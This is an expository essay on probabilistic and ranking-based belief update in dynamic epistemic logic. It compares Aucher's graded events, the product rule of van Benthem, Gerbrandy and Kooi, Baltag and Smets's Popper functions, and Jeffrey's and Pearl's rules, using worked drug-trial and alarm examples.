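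Priority update moves the choice of policy into the description of the evidence, which is a better place for it because a small, noisy trial and a large, careful one are different evidence. But the doctor still has to decide which signals the small trial involves, and an order among signals doesn't specify how much more plausible one is than another. With only a p-signal and a not-p signal, the slightest preference for the p-signal overrides everything she believed before, so both trials would have the same effect. Van Benthem notices a related difficulty when new evidence and an old belief conflict with equal strength. He asks whether a theory of belief revision should eventually deal with strengths of belief as well as beliefs, and cites work that adds Spohn's grades to dynamic logic for this purpose.

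## Dynamic logics that include grades and probabilities

An order of worlds cannot represent how strong a piece of evidence is, so some dynamic logics attach numbers, either ranks or probabilities, to both the worlds and the evidence. Logicians then define an update that combines these numbers and look for reduction axioms.

### Graded worlds and graded events

Aucher (2003), in *A Combined System for Update Logic and Belief Revision*, gives ranks to events as well as to worlds. An event is something that may be happening when information arrives, such as an announcement that a coin landed heads. Each event has a precondition, a sentence that must be true for the event to occur. It also has a rank, which measures how firmly the agent disbelieves that this is the event taking place. After the update, the new worlds are pairs of an old world w and an event e that can occur in w, with the ranks

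κ_new(w, e) = κ(w) + κ(e) − κ(precondition of e).

The difference κ(w) − κ(precondition of e) is the rank of w conditional on the precondition. The lowest-ranked world in which e can occur therefore has conditional rank 0, and the update adds the rank of e to the conditional rank of every world in which e can occur.

In the small drug trial, one event has precondition p and rank 0, and the other has precondition not-p and rank 1. At the start, p has rank 2 and not-p has rank 0.

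| World | Old rank + event − precondition | New rank |
|---|---|---|
| not-p and q | 0 + 1 − 0 | 1 |
| not-p and not-q | 1 + 1 − 0 | 2 |
| p and not-q | 2 + 0 − 2 | 0 |
| p and q | 3 + 0 − 2 | 1 |

Spohn's rule gives these ranks when the agent accepts p with firmness 1. The subtraction makes the agent accept p. Without it, the four ranks would be 1, 2, 2 and 3, and the agent would still disbelieve p, though with firmness 1 instead of 2. That seems a better response to a small trial, but Aucher wanted an update as close as possible to AGM revision and calls the subtraction its hallmark.

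Aucher's language has a belief operator for each grade. Belᵏ(C) means that C is true in every world of rank k or lower, so Bel⁰ is plain belief. The reduction axiom for these operators follows from the update formula. If the precondition of e has rank l, a pair (w, e) has a new rank of at most k exactly when the old rank of w was at most k + l − κ(e). The agent therefore believes C to grade k after the update if, for each possible event e, C was true in every world of that rank or lower where e can occur. The agent believes not-q after the trial if this condition holds for both events with k = 0. For the p-event, not-q must be true in every p-world up to rank 0 + 2 − 0 = 2, and it is. For the other event, the condition holds trivially, because no world has a rank of 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 or lower.

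The axiom has to list every value that l might take. To keep the list finite, Aucher fixes a maximum rank M and lowers any higher result to M, which can erase differences in rank. If M is 3 and the agent accepts not-p with firmness 3, the two p-worlds should move to ranks 3 and 4, but both end at 3. The agent then no longer believes that, if the drug works, the earlier trial was botched. A larger M makes such losses rarer.

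Unlike Spohn's theory, the logic can also represent what agents believe about one another. Suppose a coin lies heads up in a closed box, and someone secretly tells Ann so. Bob believes that nothing has happened, so he assigns rank 0 to that possibility and some rank α above 0 to the secret announcement. The more he suspects that Ann was told, the lower α is. After the update, Ann knows that the coin is heads up, and Bob wrongly believes that she does not know.

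Aucher proves that the update satisfies all eight AGM postulates for factual sentences. For sentences about what agents know, an ordinary announcement satisfies only three, because deleting worlds changes what the agents know. The two-event format used for the trial deletes no worlds and satisfies all eight, as long as the sentences do not mention beliefs.

The system's assumption that an event has the same rank in every world where it can occur is false, as Aucher acknowledges. For example, a favourable report can appear whether or not a drug works, but it is less surprising if the drug does work. The example above avoided this problem by using an event that can occur only if p is true, although no actual trial report guarantees that p is true.

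Turning the ranks into probabilities may not solve this, since Aucher shows that a natural translation changes the agent's opinions. Take three worlds with ranks 0, 2 and 2 and a maximum rank of 3, and let A be true only in the first. Aucher gives each world a probability proportional to 3 − rank + 1, which yields 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The agent believed A, but A is now only as probable as not-A. Aucher calls ranks aristocratic because a proposition's rank depends only on its lowest-ranked world, and probabilities democratic because a proposition's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all its worlds.

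### Announcements and the quizmaster

Barteld Kooi added probabilities directly to the logic of hard announcements in 2003. Van Benthem, Gerbrandy and Kooi (2006), in *Dynamic Update with Probabilities*, present the system's main reduction axiom. For factual sentences it is

[!A](P(C) = k) ↔ (A → P(C | A) = k).

If A is true, announcing it changes the probability of C just as conditioning on A does. Kooi proved the logic complete and decidable.

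The general axiom uses P([!A]C | A) instead of P(C | A), and the difference matters for sentences about the agent's own opinions. Let M be the Moore sentence "the drug works, and the doctor gives this a probability below one half". The probability of M given M is 1, as it is for any possible sentence. But after someone tells the doctor M, she is certain that the drug works, so M has probability 0. Van Benthem and colleagues point out an ambiguity in the common explanation of P(C | A) as the probability an agent would give C after learning A, because learning A can change whether C is true.

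Kooi's logic covers only announcements that the agent takes as certainly true. It also leaves out how the information came about, which van Benthem (2003) added in *Conditional Probability and Update Logic*. The standard illustration is the Monty Hall puzzle. A car is equally likely to be behind any of three doors. A contestant chooses door 1, and the quizmaster, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to show that it is empty. If the contestant learned only that the car is not behind door 3, doors 1 and 2 would each have probability 1/2. But the quizmaster would have opened door 3 with probability 1/2 if the car were behind door 1, and with probability 1 if it were behind door 2. Multiplying these by the prior of 1/3 gives 1/6 and 1/3, so the car is twice as likely to be behind door 2 as behind door 1, and the contestant should switch.

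### Three kinds of probability

The contestant sees clearly which door opens. Often an agent is also unsure what it has observed. For example, a colleague reads a letter from a funding agency and looks smug, which suggests an acceptance. Van Benthem, Gerbrandy and Kooi (2008), in a later version of *Dynamic Update with Probabilities*, therefore use three inputs:

- The prior probability P(w) is the agent's probability for the world w before the event.
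- The occurrence probability occ(w, e) is the probability that the event e happens if w is the actual world.
- The observation probability obs(e) is the probability that e is the event taking place, judging by the observation alone.

As in Aucher's system, the new worlds are pairs of an old world and an event that can occur there. The product rule gives them the probabilities

P_new(w, e) = P(w) · occ(w, e) · obs(e) / S,

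where S is the sum of the same product over all pairs.

The 2006 version has an example that uses all three inputs. A parent thinks it as likely as not that three-year-old Mary took a cookie, and asks her. If she took it, she admits it with probability 0.3 and denies it with probability 0.7. If she didn't, she certainly says no. Mary mumbles, and the parent thinks, with probability 0.8, that the word was "yes". The products are:

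| Possibility | Prior × occurrence × observation | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| took it, said yes | 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.12 | 0.41 |
| took it, said no | 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.07 | 0.24 |
| did not take it, said no | 0.5 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 0.34 |

The probability that Mary took the cookie rises from 0.50 to 0.19/0.29, or about 0.66. The probability that she said yes ends at only 0.41, although the parent's hearing alone suggested 0.8. This is because "yes" had a prior probability of only 0.15.

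The paper's main example is a hypochondriac who reads about a disease that affects one person in 100,000. A certain gland is swollen in 97% of people with the disease and never in people without it. He feels the gland but, having no medical training, cannot tell whether it is swollen, so he gives each possibility an observation probability of 50%. The products for the disease add up to 0.00001 × (0.97 + 0.03) × 0.5, and the product for health is 0.99999 × 1 × 0.5. The factor 0.5 cancels, so the probability of the disease is still 1 in 100,000, which is right because he has learned nothing. If he had given "swollen" an observation probability of 90%, the probability of the disease would have risen to about 9 in 100,000.

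Jeffrey's rule would give a disastrous result if the hypochondriac took 50% as his new probability that the gland is swollen. He would have to give the disease a probability of at least 50%, because only people with the disease have a swollen gland. But the input to Jeffrey's rule should be the agent's opinion after taking everything into account, and the hypochondriac's 50% describes only what he feels with his fingers, so the result is not an objection to the rule. Van Benthem, Gerbrandy and Kooi (2009) say explicitly in the published version of *Dynamic Update with Probabilities* that they treat observation probabilities as evidence about the event.

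### The drug example under the product rule

Suppose the report of the small drug trial, considered on its own, favours p with an observation probability of 0.70. Two events represent the report. One has observation probability 0.70 and can occur only if p is true, and the other has observation probability 0.30 and can occur only if p is false.

| World | Prior × observation | After the trial | After the audit |
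|---|---|---|---|
| not-p and q | 0.56 × 0.30 = 0.168 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| not-p and not-q | 0.24 × 0.30 = 0.072 | 0.19 | 0 |
| p and not-q | 0.12 × 0.70 = 0.084 | 0.22 | 0 |
| p and q | 0.08 × 0.70 = 0.056 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

The probability that the drug works rises from 0.20 to 0.14/0.38, or about 0.37, and falls to 0.25 after the audit. With the same 0.70 as its input, Jeffrey's rule gave 0.70 and then 0.57.

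The table would look the same if the doctor had read the report clearly but knew that such reports are imperfect. Let the report be favourable with probability 0.70 if the drug works and 0.30 if it does not. The doctor is certain that it was favourable, so the occurrence probabilities now supply the same factors. Van Benthem and colleagues show that occurrence probabilities can generally absorb observation probabilities, and vice versa, if one redefines the events. They still think the distinction is worth keeping, which seems right because the two kinds of probability have different sources. One can estimate from many trials how often trials of a given size mislead, but how clearly someone heard a mumbled word depends on that occasion.

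The product rule can also increase the number of worlds, whereas ordinary conditioning can only reduce it. The hypochondriac started with two worlds, disease and health, and ends with three, because the disease can occur with or without a swollen gland. Van Benthem and colleagues count the ability to add worlds as a practical advantage, because people who reason about probability have more trouble choosing the right probability space than doing the calculations.

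### Why the language needs linear inequalities

A reduction axiom must express the new probabilities in terms of the old ones. Under the product rule, each new probability is a fraction whose numerator and denominator are sums of weighted old probabilities. To state that such a fraction has a certain value, one has to multiply out the denominator, and the result is a comparison of several old probabilities.

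For example, take the sentence "after the trial, q has a probability of at least one half". It is true exactly when the products for the q-worlds add up to at least as much as those for the not-q worlds. With the factors 0.70 and 0.30, multiplied by ten, this becomes

7·P(p and q) + 3·P(not-p and q) − 7·P(p and not-q) − 3·P(not-p and not-q) ≥ 0.

In the drug example, the left side is 0.56 + 1.68 − 0.84 − 0.72 = 0.68, so the sentence is true. Infinitely many combinations of old probabilities satisfy the inequality, and no finite combination of formulas of the form P(A) = k is true of exactly those combinations. A language limited to such formulas could therefore express the update's result but not the condition on the old probabilities that leads to it.

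Van Benthem and colleagues therefore use a language that Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern had developed, which allows any inequality of the form

a₁·P(A₁) + … + aₙ·P(Aₙ) ≥ b,

with rational numbers as coefficients. If one of these inequalities describes the probabilities after an update, another inequality of the same form describes the condition before it. Updates can thus follow one another without ever leading out of the language. As in the logics of upgrade, completeness then follows by translation into the static language. The proof assumes that the language can express the occurrence and observation probabilities as coefficients.

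### The dark room and the weight of the past

Van Benthem and colleagues compare their rule with Jeffrey's using an example adapted from Halpern. An object in a dark room has one of five equally probable colours. Red, yellow and green are light, and brown and black are dark. A look at the object indicates, with probability 3/4, that it is dark.

Jeffrey's rule sets the probability of a dark colour to 3/4, so brown and black have 3/8 each and the light colours 1/12 each. The product rule multiplies these new values for dark and light by their prior probabilities, which gives 2/5 × 3/4 = 0.30 for dark and 3/5 × 1/4 = 0.15 for light. After normalising, the probability of a dark colour is 2/3.

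The paper describes this result as an interpolation between the prior of 2/5 and the observation's 3/4, which is right for this case but misleading in general. If four of the five colours were dark, the prior would be 4/5 and the product rule would give 12/13, which is higher than both. The rule multiplies the odds of a dark colour by three whatever the prior, so two pieces of evidence that agree reinforce each other.

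The right answer depends on what the 3/4 means, which is unclear from the story. Van Benthem and colleagues doubt that discarding the prior is right here, but they regard Jeffrey's rule as too well established to leave out. They draw on the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who argued in the 1950s that agents can reasonably differ in how much weight they give to past experience and to new evidence. If an agent gives not-p a probability of 0.9 and then observes something that indicates p with probability 0.9, the product rule gives p a probability of 0.5. A more conservative agent might stay closer to its old opinion, and a more radical one might follow the observation.

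To represent such agents, they give each of the three inputs a weight between 0 and 1. The preconditions divide the worlds into cells, such as light and dark. If w belongs to the cell E, the weighted rule makes the new probability of (w, e) proportional to

P(w | E) · P(E)^α · occ(w, e)^β · obs(e)^γ.

A weight of 1 gives an input its full effect, and a weight of 0 removes that effect, because any number to the power 0 counts as 1. The weight α applies only to the probability of the cell, so it doesn't change the ratios between worlds in the same cell before the evidence is applied. For example, an agent that distrusts its prior opinion about a disease has no reason to change its opinion about where it parked the car. (The paper's final definition prints P(w)^α, but its preceding formula and the argument require P(E)^α.)

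With all three weights at 1, this is the product rule. To get Jeffrey's rule, one adds a "light" signal that can occur only if the object is light and a "dark" signal that can occur only if it is dark, with observation probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4. One then sets α = 0, β = 0 and γ = 1, and sums only over pairs that can occur. The result is P(red | light) × 1/4 = 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12 for red and 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8 for brown, as Jeffrey's rule requires. Each signal is certain to occur in its own cell, so β has no effect here and the two rules differ only because of α. At α = 1/2, with γ still at 1, the probability of a dark colour is about 0.71.

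Recovering Jeffrey's rule in this way shows that one formula can cover both rules, but it does not show that the choice between them is a matter of temperament. If the hypochondriac sets α to 0 and leaves the other weights at 1, he gives the disease a probability of 50%, which is an error of reasoning because it ignores how rare the disease is. Dropping the prior is appropriate only if the new number already reflects it, and whether it does depends on the evidence.

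The opposite policy, with weights of 1, 0 and 0, is supposed to ignore the evidence, but it can still change the probabilities. Van Benthem and colleagues say that it preserves the prior when the evidence rules out no world, but this also requires that the same number of events can occur in each world. In the hypochondriac example, two events can occur if the disease is present and only one if it is absent. Because the policy counts each possible event equally, the probability of the disease doubles to about 2 in 100,000.

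Jeffrey's rule also differs from the product rule in what it takes as input. A product update starts from what must have been true for the event to occur, while Jeffrey's rule starts from the probabilities that should result, such as 3/4 for a dark colour. An agent can always adopt the required probability for a factual sentence with positive probability, but not always for a sentence about its own opinions. For example, an agent that knows its own probabilities cannot raise the probability of "p is true, and I give p a probability below one half" to 0.9, because p would then have a probability of at least 0.9 and the second half of the sentence would be false.

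### Certainties that an agent can revise

In all these systems, as under conditioning, a world with probability 0 stays at 0. If the evidence rules out every world with positive probability, S is 0. The product rule then by stipulation gives every new world probability 0, which leaves the agent with no opinion. This is a serious gap if belief is certainty, because the agent could never recover from a false belief.

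Baltag and Smets (2008), in *Probabilistic dynamic belief revision*, identify belief with certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic update in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* derives this choice from two requirements: belief is probability at or above a fixed threshold, and an agent that believes several sentences also believes their conjunction. The lottery argument shows that only a threshold of 1 satisfies both in general. Beliefs can be false, so an agent that learns the truth must be able to condition on a sentence to which it gave probability 0.

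Baltag and Smets make this possible by taking conditional probability as basic, following an approach that Karl Popper and Alfréd Rényi developed. The function μ(A | B) satisfies three laws:

- μ(A | A) = 1.
- If A and B exclude each other, μ(A or B | C) = μ(A | C) + μ(B | C), provided that C is possible.
- μ(A and B | C) = μ(A | B and C) · μ(B | C).

The probability of A, P(A), is μ(A | C) where C is a tautology. When B has positive probability, the last law gives the usual ratio P(A and B)/P(B). When B has probability 0, the law reduces to 0 = μ(A | B) × 0, which any value of μ(A | B) satisfies. The agent can therefore have definite opinions about what holds if B is true, even while being certain that B is false.

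Suppose the doctor is certain that the drug does not work. She gives "not-p and q" a probability of 0.7 and "not-p and not-q" 0.3. Both p-worlds have probability 0, but conditional on p, she gives q a probability of 0.4 and not-q 0.6. If she learns for certain that the drug works, she adopts these conditional probabilities.

With finitely many worlds, it is enough to compare them in pairs. Baltag and Smets define the priority of w over v as

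(w, v) = μ(w | w or v),

the probability that w is the actual world, given that one of the two is. The priority of "not-p and q" over "not-p and not-q" is 0.7, and its priority over each p-world is 1. The priority of "p and not-q" over "p and q" is 0.6, although both have probability 0. The priorities in each direction add up to 1 for different worlds. They also fit together like odds: the odds of w against v are the odds of w against u multiplied by the odds of u against v, unless this would mean multiplying 0 by infinity. Baltag and Smets prove that every assignment of priorities with these properties corresponds to exactly one function μ.

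Events have priorities too, and the update uses them to compare pairs of a world and an event. If the agent is certain which of two events occurred, given that one of them did, the pair with that event gets priority 1 over the other, whatever the agent thought of the worlds. Otherwise, the update multiplies the odds between the worlds by the odds between the events. For the original doctor, who gave p a probability of 0.20, a p-event with priority 0.7 over a not-p event raises that probability to 0.37, as under the product rule. If the p-event has priority 1, every p-world gets priority 1 over every not-p world, as after a lexicographic upgrade.

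With this combination, the doctor who is certain that the drug does not work can revise her belief only in response to evidence that is itself certain. Her odds for any p-world against a not-p world are 0, and multiplying 0 by finite odds leaves 0. Even a hundred favourable trials with priority 0.7 therefore have no effect on her belief, but a single event with priority 1 overturns it. Ranks don't have this problem, because evidence of finite firmness can overturn any belief of finite firmness.

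### What the match with plausibility orders covers

Baltag and Smets also prove that their models correspond to plausibility orders. To turn a probabilistic model into an order, one counts w as at least as plausible as v whenever w's priority over v, written (w, v), is above 0. To go back, one sets this priority to 1 if w is strictly more plausible than v, 0 if it is strictly less plausible, and 1/2 if they are equally plausible. Both conversions preserve the truth values of all formulas about knowledge and safe belief (belief that no true information about the facts can overturn), and therefore also of those about plain and conditional belief. The same axioms are complete for both kinds of model, so the same formulas of this language are valid in both.

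The correspondence does not preserve degrees. Two worlds with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 both have positive priority over each other, so they become equally plausible, and translating back gives each a probability of 1/2. In the drug example, all four worlds start with positive probability, so they also become equally plausible. Translating back gives each world 1/4, which raises the probability that the drug works from 0.20 to 0.50. The translation therefore does not produce the order that the example used from the start, in which "not-p and q" is most plausible. Because it makes all four worlds equally plausible, the agent has no beliefs about p or q in Baltag and Smets's sense.

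Their full language can express such degrees. One of its formulas means that the agent safely believes C to degree x, that is, C keeps a probability of at least x given any true information. Suppose the drug works and the earlier trial was sound. The doctor gives p a probability of 0.20, but if she learned only the truth that "p and not-q" is false, the probability would drop to 0.08/0.88, or about 0.09. Her belief in p is therefore safe to a degree of at most about 0.09. The theorem does not apply to such formulas, and in 2016 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still listed finding a complete set of axioms for them as an open problem.

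In *Interpreting an action from what we perceive and what we expect*, Aucher (2007) found another way to make certainties revisable while keeping probabilities. Worlds the agent considers possible have ordinary probabilities, and worlds that would surprise it have infinitesimal ones, which are greater than 0 but smaller than every positive real number. Someone playing poker with a trusted friend might assign probability ε to the friend having cheated once and ε² to the friend having cheated five times. Aucher drops any term infinitely smaller than the rest of a sum, so 1 + ε = 1. The player is therefore convinced that the friend is honest, but can still revise this conviction. Aucher proves that the update satisfies the AGM postulates.

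Infinitesimals can represent distances that pairwise priorities leave out. An honest friend has priority 1 over a cheat whether the cheating has probability ε or ε², but cheating is a more distant possibility at ε², just as a world of rank 2 is further away than one of rank 1. Infinitesimals also allow strong evidence to cancel a conviction without reversing it. Suppose the doctor is convinced that the drug does not work and gives the p-worlds 0.6ε and 0.4ε. She then receives evidence with a weight of 1 if the drug works and only ε if it does not. Multiplying leaves p and not-p with equal weight, so each has a probability of one half. Ordinary evidence with odds of seven to three still has no effect on her conviction after any finite number of repetitions.

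## What a soft observation fixes, and whether order should matter

Given the same 0.70 from the small drug trial, Jeffrey's rule raises the probability that the drug works from 0.20 to 0.70, but the product rule raises it only to 0.37. The results differ because the 0.70 can be read in two ways, which Goldszmidt and Pearl call type J and type L. A type J report gives the agent's new degree of acceptance "all things considered", while a type L report gives only the support from the new evidence, with "nothing else considered".

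Koops (2022), in *Learning from soft evidence*, gives an example. About 3% of the cars in a city are red, and a witness to a speeding offence is 70% sure that the car was red. If the witness has already allowed for the rarity of red cars, the police should adopt 0.70 as their probability. If the 70% describes only what the witness saw, the police have to combine it with the 3%. Weighing 0.03 × 0.7 = 0.021 for red against 0.97 × 0.3 = 0.291 for other colours gives a probability of about 0.07 that the car was red.

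### Virtual evidence

Judea Pearl's method for type L reports is called virtual evidence. The agent introduces a sentence Obs that stands for whatever it observed, even if it cannot put the observation into words, and conditions on Obs in the ordinary way. For this it needs only the Bayes factor

λ = P(Obs | E) / P(Obs | not-E),

which is how many times likelier the observation is if E is true than if E is false. The new odds of E are λ times the old odds. Probabilities conditional on E and on not-E stay the same, so the method is as rigid as Jeffrey's rule.

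An observation's effect depends only on the ratio of its probabilities, so probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 have the same effect as 0.07 and 0.03. The agent can therefore judge the ratio after Kotaro's telephone call, without a prior probability for every sound it might hear. This answers the objection that treating the call as conditioning would require such priors.

An agent that knows its old probabilities can convert either kind of input into the other. For example, moving p from 0.20 to 0.70 raises its odds from 1/4 to 7/3, a Bayes factor of 9.33. Jacobs (2018), in *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind*, credits the general translations to Hei Chan and Adnan Darwiche. Any single change of opinion can therefore be described as either type J or type L. The two types differ in what stays fixed when the same evidence reaches an agent with different opinions, which is why order affects them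 differently.

### Order in the drug example

Suppose the audit of the earlier trial is no longer conclusive and, if it comes first, raises the probability of q from 0.64 to 0.90, a Bayes factor of 5.06. The agent can treat the two pieces of evidence as new probabilities or as Bayes factors.

| Inputs | Trial first, then audit | Audit first, then trial |
|---|---|---|
| New probabilities: 0.70 for p, 0.90 for q | p 0.60, q 0.90 | p 0.70, q 0.82 |
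| Bayes factors: 9.33 for p, 5.06 for q | p 0.61, q 0.83 | p 0.61, q 0.83 |

In the first row, the later input always sets the final value of its own sentence. If the trial comes first, it leaves p at 0.70 and q at 0.49, and the audit then raises q to 0.90 and lowers p to 0.60. If the audit comes first, p drops to about 0.15, and the trial then raises it to 0.70.

In the second row, the agent multiplies the weight of every p-world by 9.33 and of every q-world by 5.06, then rescales. Multiplication gives the same product in either order, so the final probabilities are the same too.

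The difference is larger if the audit makes q certain. If the trial sets the probability of p to 0.70, p ends at 0.57 when the trial comes first and at 0.70 when the audit comes first. The 0.70 is hard to accept if the trial is the same in both cases, because an agent that already knows the earlier trial was sound should need stronger evidence to reach it. If the trial instead contributes a Bayes factor of 9.33, p ends at 0.57 in either order.

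According to the mathematician Carl Wagner's *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability*, Rudolf Carnap had explained the source of the trouble in letters to Jeffrey in the late 1950s. An agent's new probability depends on old evidence as well as new, so different new evidence can lead to the same probability. In the drug example, raising q to 0.90 requires a Bayes factor of 5.1 before the trial but about 9.4 after it. Raising p to 0.70 requires a factor of 9.3 before the audit and about 13.7 after it. The first row of the table therefore shows two different bodies of evidence, rather than one arriving in two orders.

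This answers the objection that Jeffrey's rule gives different results from the same evidence, but only if the agent chooses each new probability in light of everything it has learned so far. An agent that attaches 0.70 to the trial report and applies it regardless of when the report arrives is making a mistake.

### Field's rule and Wagner's results

In 1978, the philosopher Hartry Field rewrote Jeffrey's rule so that its input describes the new evidence alone. In Wagner's notation, the rule for a partition E₁, …, Eₙ is

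P_new(A) = Σ Gᵢ · P(A and Eᵢ) / Σ Gᵢ · P(Eᵢ),

where Gᵢ is the geometric mean of the Bayes factors for Eᵢ against each of the n cells, including itself. Field wrote Gᵢ as e to the power αᵢ and took αᵢ to measure the direct effect of a sensory stimulus. With two cells, the values of α are plus and minus half the natural logarithm of the Bayes factor. The trial has α = 1.12 for p and −1.12 for not-p, and successive inputs on the same cells simply add their values.

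Daniel Garber objected in 1980 that repeating one stimulus would then drive a probability towards 1. An agent that read the same trial report three times would move p from 0.20 to 0.70, then to 0.96, then to 0.995, though it had learned nothing after the first reading. Wagner answered in 2002 that one can keep Field's mathematics and drop his claim about stimuli. A Bayes factor represents what the agent learns, and the agent learns nothing from a second reading, so the factor for that reading is 1.

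Type J inputs have the opposite problem. As Delgrande points out, setting a probability to a value it already has changes nothing. That is right when the agent rereads the same report, but wrong when it receives a second, independent report, which ought to increase its confidence. With either format, the agent still has to judge whether the evidence is new.

Wagner also sets out when two Jeffrey updates commute, that is, give the same result in either order. Diaconis and Zabell proved that if both orders use the same new probabilities, the updates commute exactly when each leaves the probabilities of the other's cells unchanged, a condition they call Jeffrey independence. The drug example violates this condition because the trial also lowers q.

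Even if the new probabilities differ between the two orders, both orders lead to the same final probabilities when each piece of evidence has the same Bayes factors in both. Equal Bayes factors are also necessary if, for any two cells of either partition, some cell of the other overlaps both with positive probability. The drug example meets this condition because all four worlds have positive probability.

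Jeffrey had tried a simpler measure, the ratio of a cell's new probability to its old one. For the trial, this ratio is 3.5 for p and 0.375 for not-p. But if the agent applies these ratios after the soft audit, when p is at 0.146, it gets 0.51 for p and 0.32 for not-p, which add up to 0.83 instead of 1. Rescaling them to sum to 1 gives p a probability of 0.61, as in the table. Rescaling works because it preserves the ratio between 3.5 and 0.375, which is the Bayes factor. Jeffrey found this fix after learning of the error but never discussed it in print.

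### Weisberg's dilemma

In *Commutativity or Holism?* (2009), Weisberg argued that the commutativity gained by using Bayes factors does not justify giving up holism, the view that how an experience bears on a belief always depends on background beliefs. For instance, an agent that knows the patients' records were mixed up should give a favourable trial report no weight.

Suppose a mix-up in the records is initially independent of whether the drug works, and the agent updates only on p and not-p. If the agent gives the report a Bayes factor of 9.33 whatever it believes about the records, the updates commute, but p ends at 0.70 in both orders even though the mix-up makes the report worthless. If the factor instead depends on the agent's beliefs about the records, the order matters. An agent that learns of the mix-up first uses a factor of 1 and leaves p at 0.20. An agent that reads the report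 first raises p to 0.70, and rigidity requires p to stay there when the agent learns of the mix-up. Weisberg concluded that both conditioning and Jeffrey's rule are fundamentally anti-holistic.

Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, replies, much as Miller does, that Weisberg has chosen a partition on which rigidity fails. In the trial example, the cells of a suitable partition also specify whether the records are sound. Suppose the probability of a mix-up is 0.10. If the records are sound, a favourable report has probability 0.9 if the drug works and 0.1 if it does not. If they are mixed up, it has probability 0.5 in both cases. The report then raises p from 0.20 to 0.61, and learning of the mix-up returns it to 0.20. If we learn of the mix-up first, p stays at 0.20 throughout.

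In this version the report's weight in each cell is fixed, so the updates commute. The report's overall effect on p still depends on how probable the agent considers a mix-up, as holism requires. The dilemma arises only if one insists on a single factor for p against not-p. As with Miller's reply, this works only if the agent has thought of the mix-up beforehand.

Weisberg later extended his objection to ranking theory. In *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm*, Huber (2014) denies that the problem arises for either ranking theory or Jeffrey's rule. The mix-up example supports Wagner and Huber's view that the rules can represent such evidence.

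### The same choice for ranks

An agent with ranks can also either set a firmness or shift by an amount. Spohn's rule, which sets the new firmness of E, is the type J version. For a type L report of strength L, Goldszmidt and Pearl require

κ_new(not-E) − κ_new(E) = κ(not-E) − κ(E) + L,

and the agent keeps all ranks conditional on E and on not-E.

They illustrate the difference with a party. The hosts believe that if Mary comes, Bill will stay at home, and they give rank 5 to both coming and rank 0 to everything else. Seeing Mary very well dressed, they come to believe with firmness 3 that she will attend, and so that Bill will not. Then someone reports a strong hunch, of strength 3, that Bill is coming. If the informant knows nothing about Mary, the hosts should shift by 3, which leaves them with no opinion about whether either guest will come. If he has already considered everything they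 know, they should believe with firmness 3 that Bill will come, and they now also believe that Mary will not. (The paper gives this last belief firmness 3, but its own formula yields 2.)

The drug example shows the effect of order. Setting p to firmness 1 at the start shifts it by 3, since p began at rank 2. If the soft audit then raises the firmness of q from 1 to 2, that is a shift of 1.

| Inputs | Trial first, then audit | Audit first, then trial |
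|---|---|---|
| Set firmness: 1 for p, 2 for q | no opinion on p; believes q | believes p; no opinion on q |
| Shift: 3 for p, 1 for q | no opinion on p or q | no opinion on p or q |

Here the order changes what the agent believes outright. Goldszmidt and Pearl add a practical argument for shifts. To process several type J reports at once, the agent would need a firmness for every combination of the reported sentences, which is impractical when there are many sentences, but it can process type L reports one at a time.

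### Plausibility upgrades

Dynamic doxastic logics offer no such choice, because an upgrade specifies neither how firm the resulting belief should be nor how much it should shift. Suppose the doctor treats both the trial and the audit as soft information. With conservative upgrades, she ends up believing not-p and q if the trial comes first, but p and not-q if the audit does. With lexicographic upgrades, she believes both p and q in either order, but the order determines which possibility she ranks second. If she then learns that p and q are not both true, she keeps whichever of the two she accepted later.

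Like type J inputs, upgrades thus give priority to the latest information. Also like type J inputs, they have no further effect when repeated immediately with the same p, so ten independent trials in a row would affect the doctor no more than one.

### Is order dependence a fault?

Later evidence is often better, but Bayes factors can account for this without order dependence. A large trial usually follows a small one, and it should carry more weight if they disagree. If the small trial multiplies the odds of p by 9.33 and the large one divides them by 100, the large trial outweighs the small one in either order. A doctor who reads the large trial first has no reason to give the small one more weight just because she read it second.

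The same point applies to Koops's witnesses. If the police treat each statement as a new probability for "the car was red", they end up with the opinion of whoever spoke last. This makes sense only if the last witness has taken the earlier testimony into account, as sometimes happens. For example, a review that already includes the small trial should replace a doctor's opinion based on that trial, because multiplying the two together would count the trial twice. Jacobs mentions a system of communicating agents whose designers explicitly require each agent to replace its own opinion on a shared variable with that of the agent reporting to it.

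Later evidence can also deserve priority because the facts have changed. A patient who tests positive on Monday and negative on Friday may have recovered in between. However, "infected on Monday" and "infected on Friday" are different sentences, and an agent that distinguishes them can process the two results in either order.

Jacobs suggests that Jeffrey's rule has another possible advantage, since human minds are also sensitive to order. "Alice is pregnant; Bob visits Alice" brings a different picture to mind when the two sentences are reversed. This may be a reason to use Jeffrey's rule to model how people think, but it doesn't give people a reason to think that way. Order dependence is a fault whenever it leads an agent to different conclusions from the same evidence about unchanging facts. It is harmless when the order is itself informative, as when the last witness has heard the others.

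### Comparisons of Jeffrey's and Pearl's rules

The choice between Jeffrey's rule and Pearl's can make a large difference. Jacobs discusses a textbook question about someone who is 70% sure of having heard a burglar alarm. The prior probability of a burglary is 1%, and the alarm sounds in 99% of burglaries. Without a burglary, it almost never sounds except during earthquakes, which are very rare. Jeffrey's rule gives a 69% probability of a burglary, which is the textbook's answer, and Pearl's rule gives 2%.

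The phrase "70% sure" is compatible with both answers, so which one is right depends on what the person heard. If they initially thought there was a 1% probability that the alarm rang, they need an experience about 230 times as likely with the alarm ringing as without it to become 70% sure, all things considered. On Pearl's reading, the experience was only 7/3 times as likely. A clear ringing through a closed window might justify the first ratio, and a faint hum might justify the second.

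Jacobs describes Jeffrey's rule as correcting one's opinion to fit a new state of affairs and Pearl's as improving it by taking account of evidence, but admits that this guidance is vague. The rules differ more clearly in when they leave beliefs unchanged. Pearl's rule does so if the observation is equally likely whether the proposition it bears on is true or false, and Jeffrey's does so if the input matches what the agent already expected.

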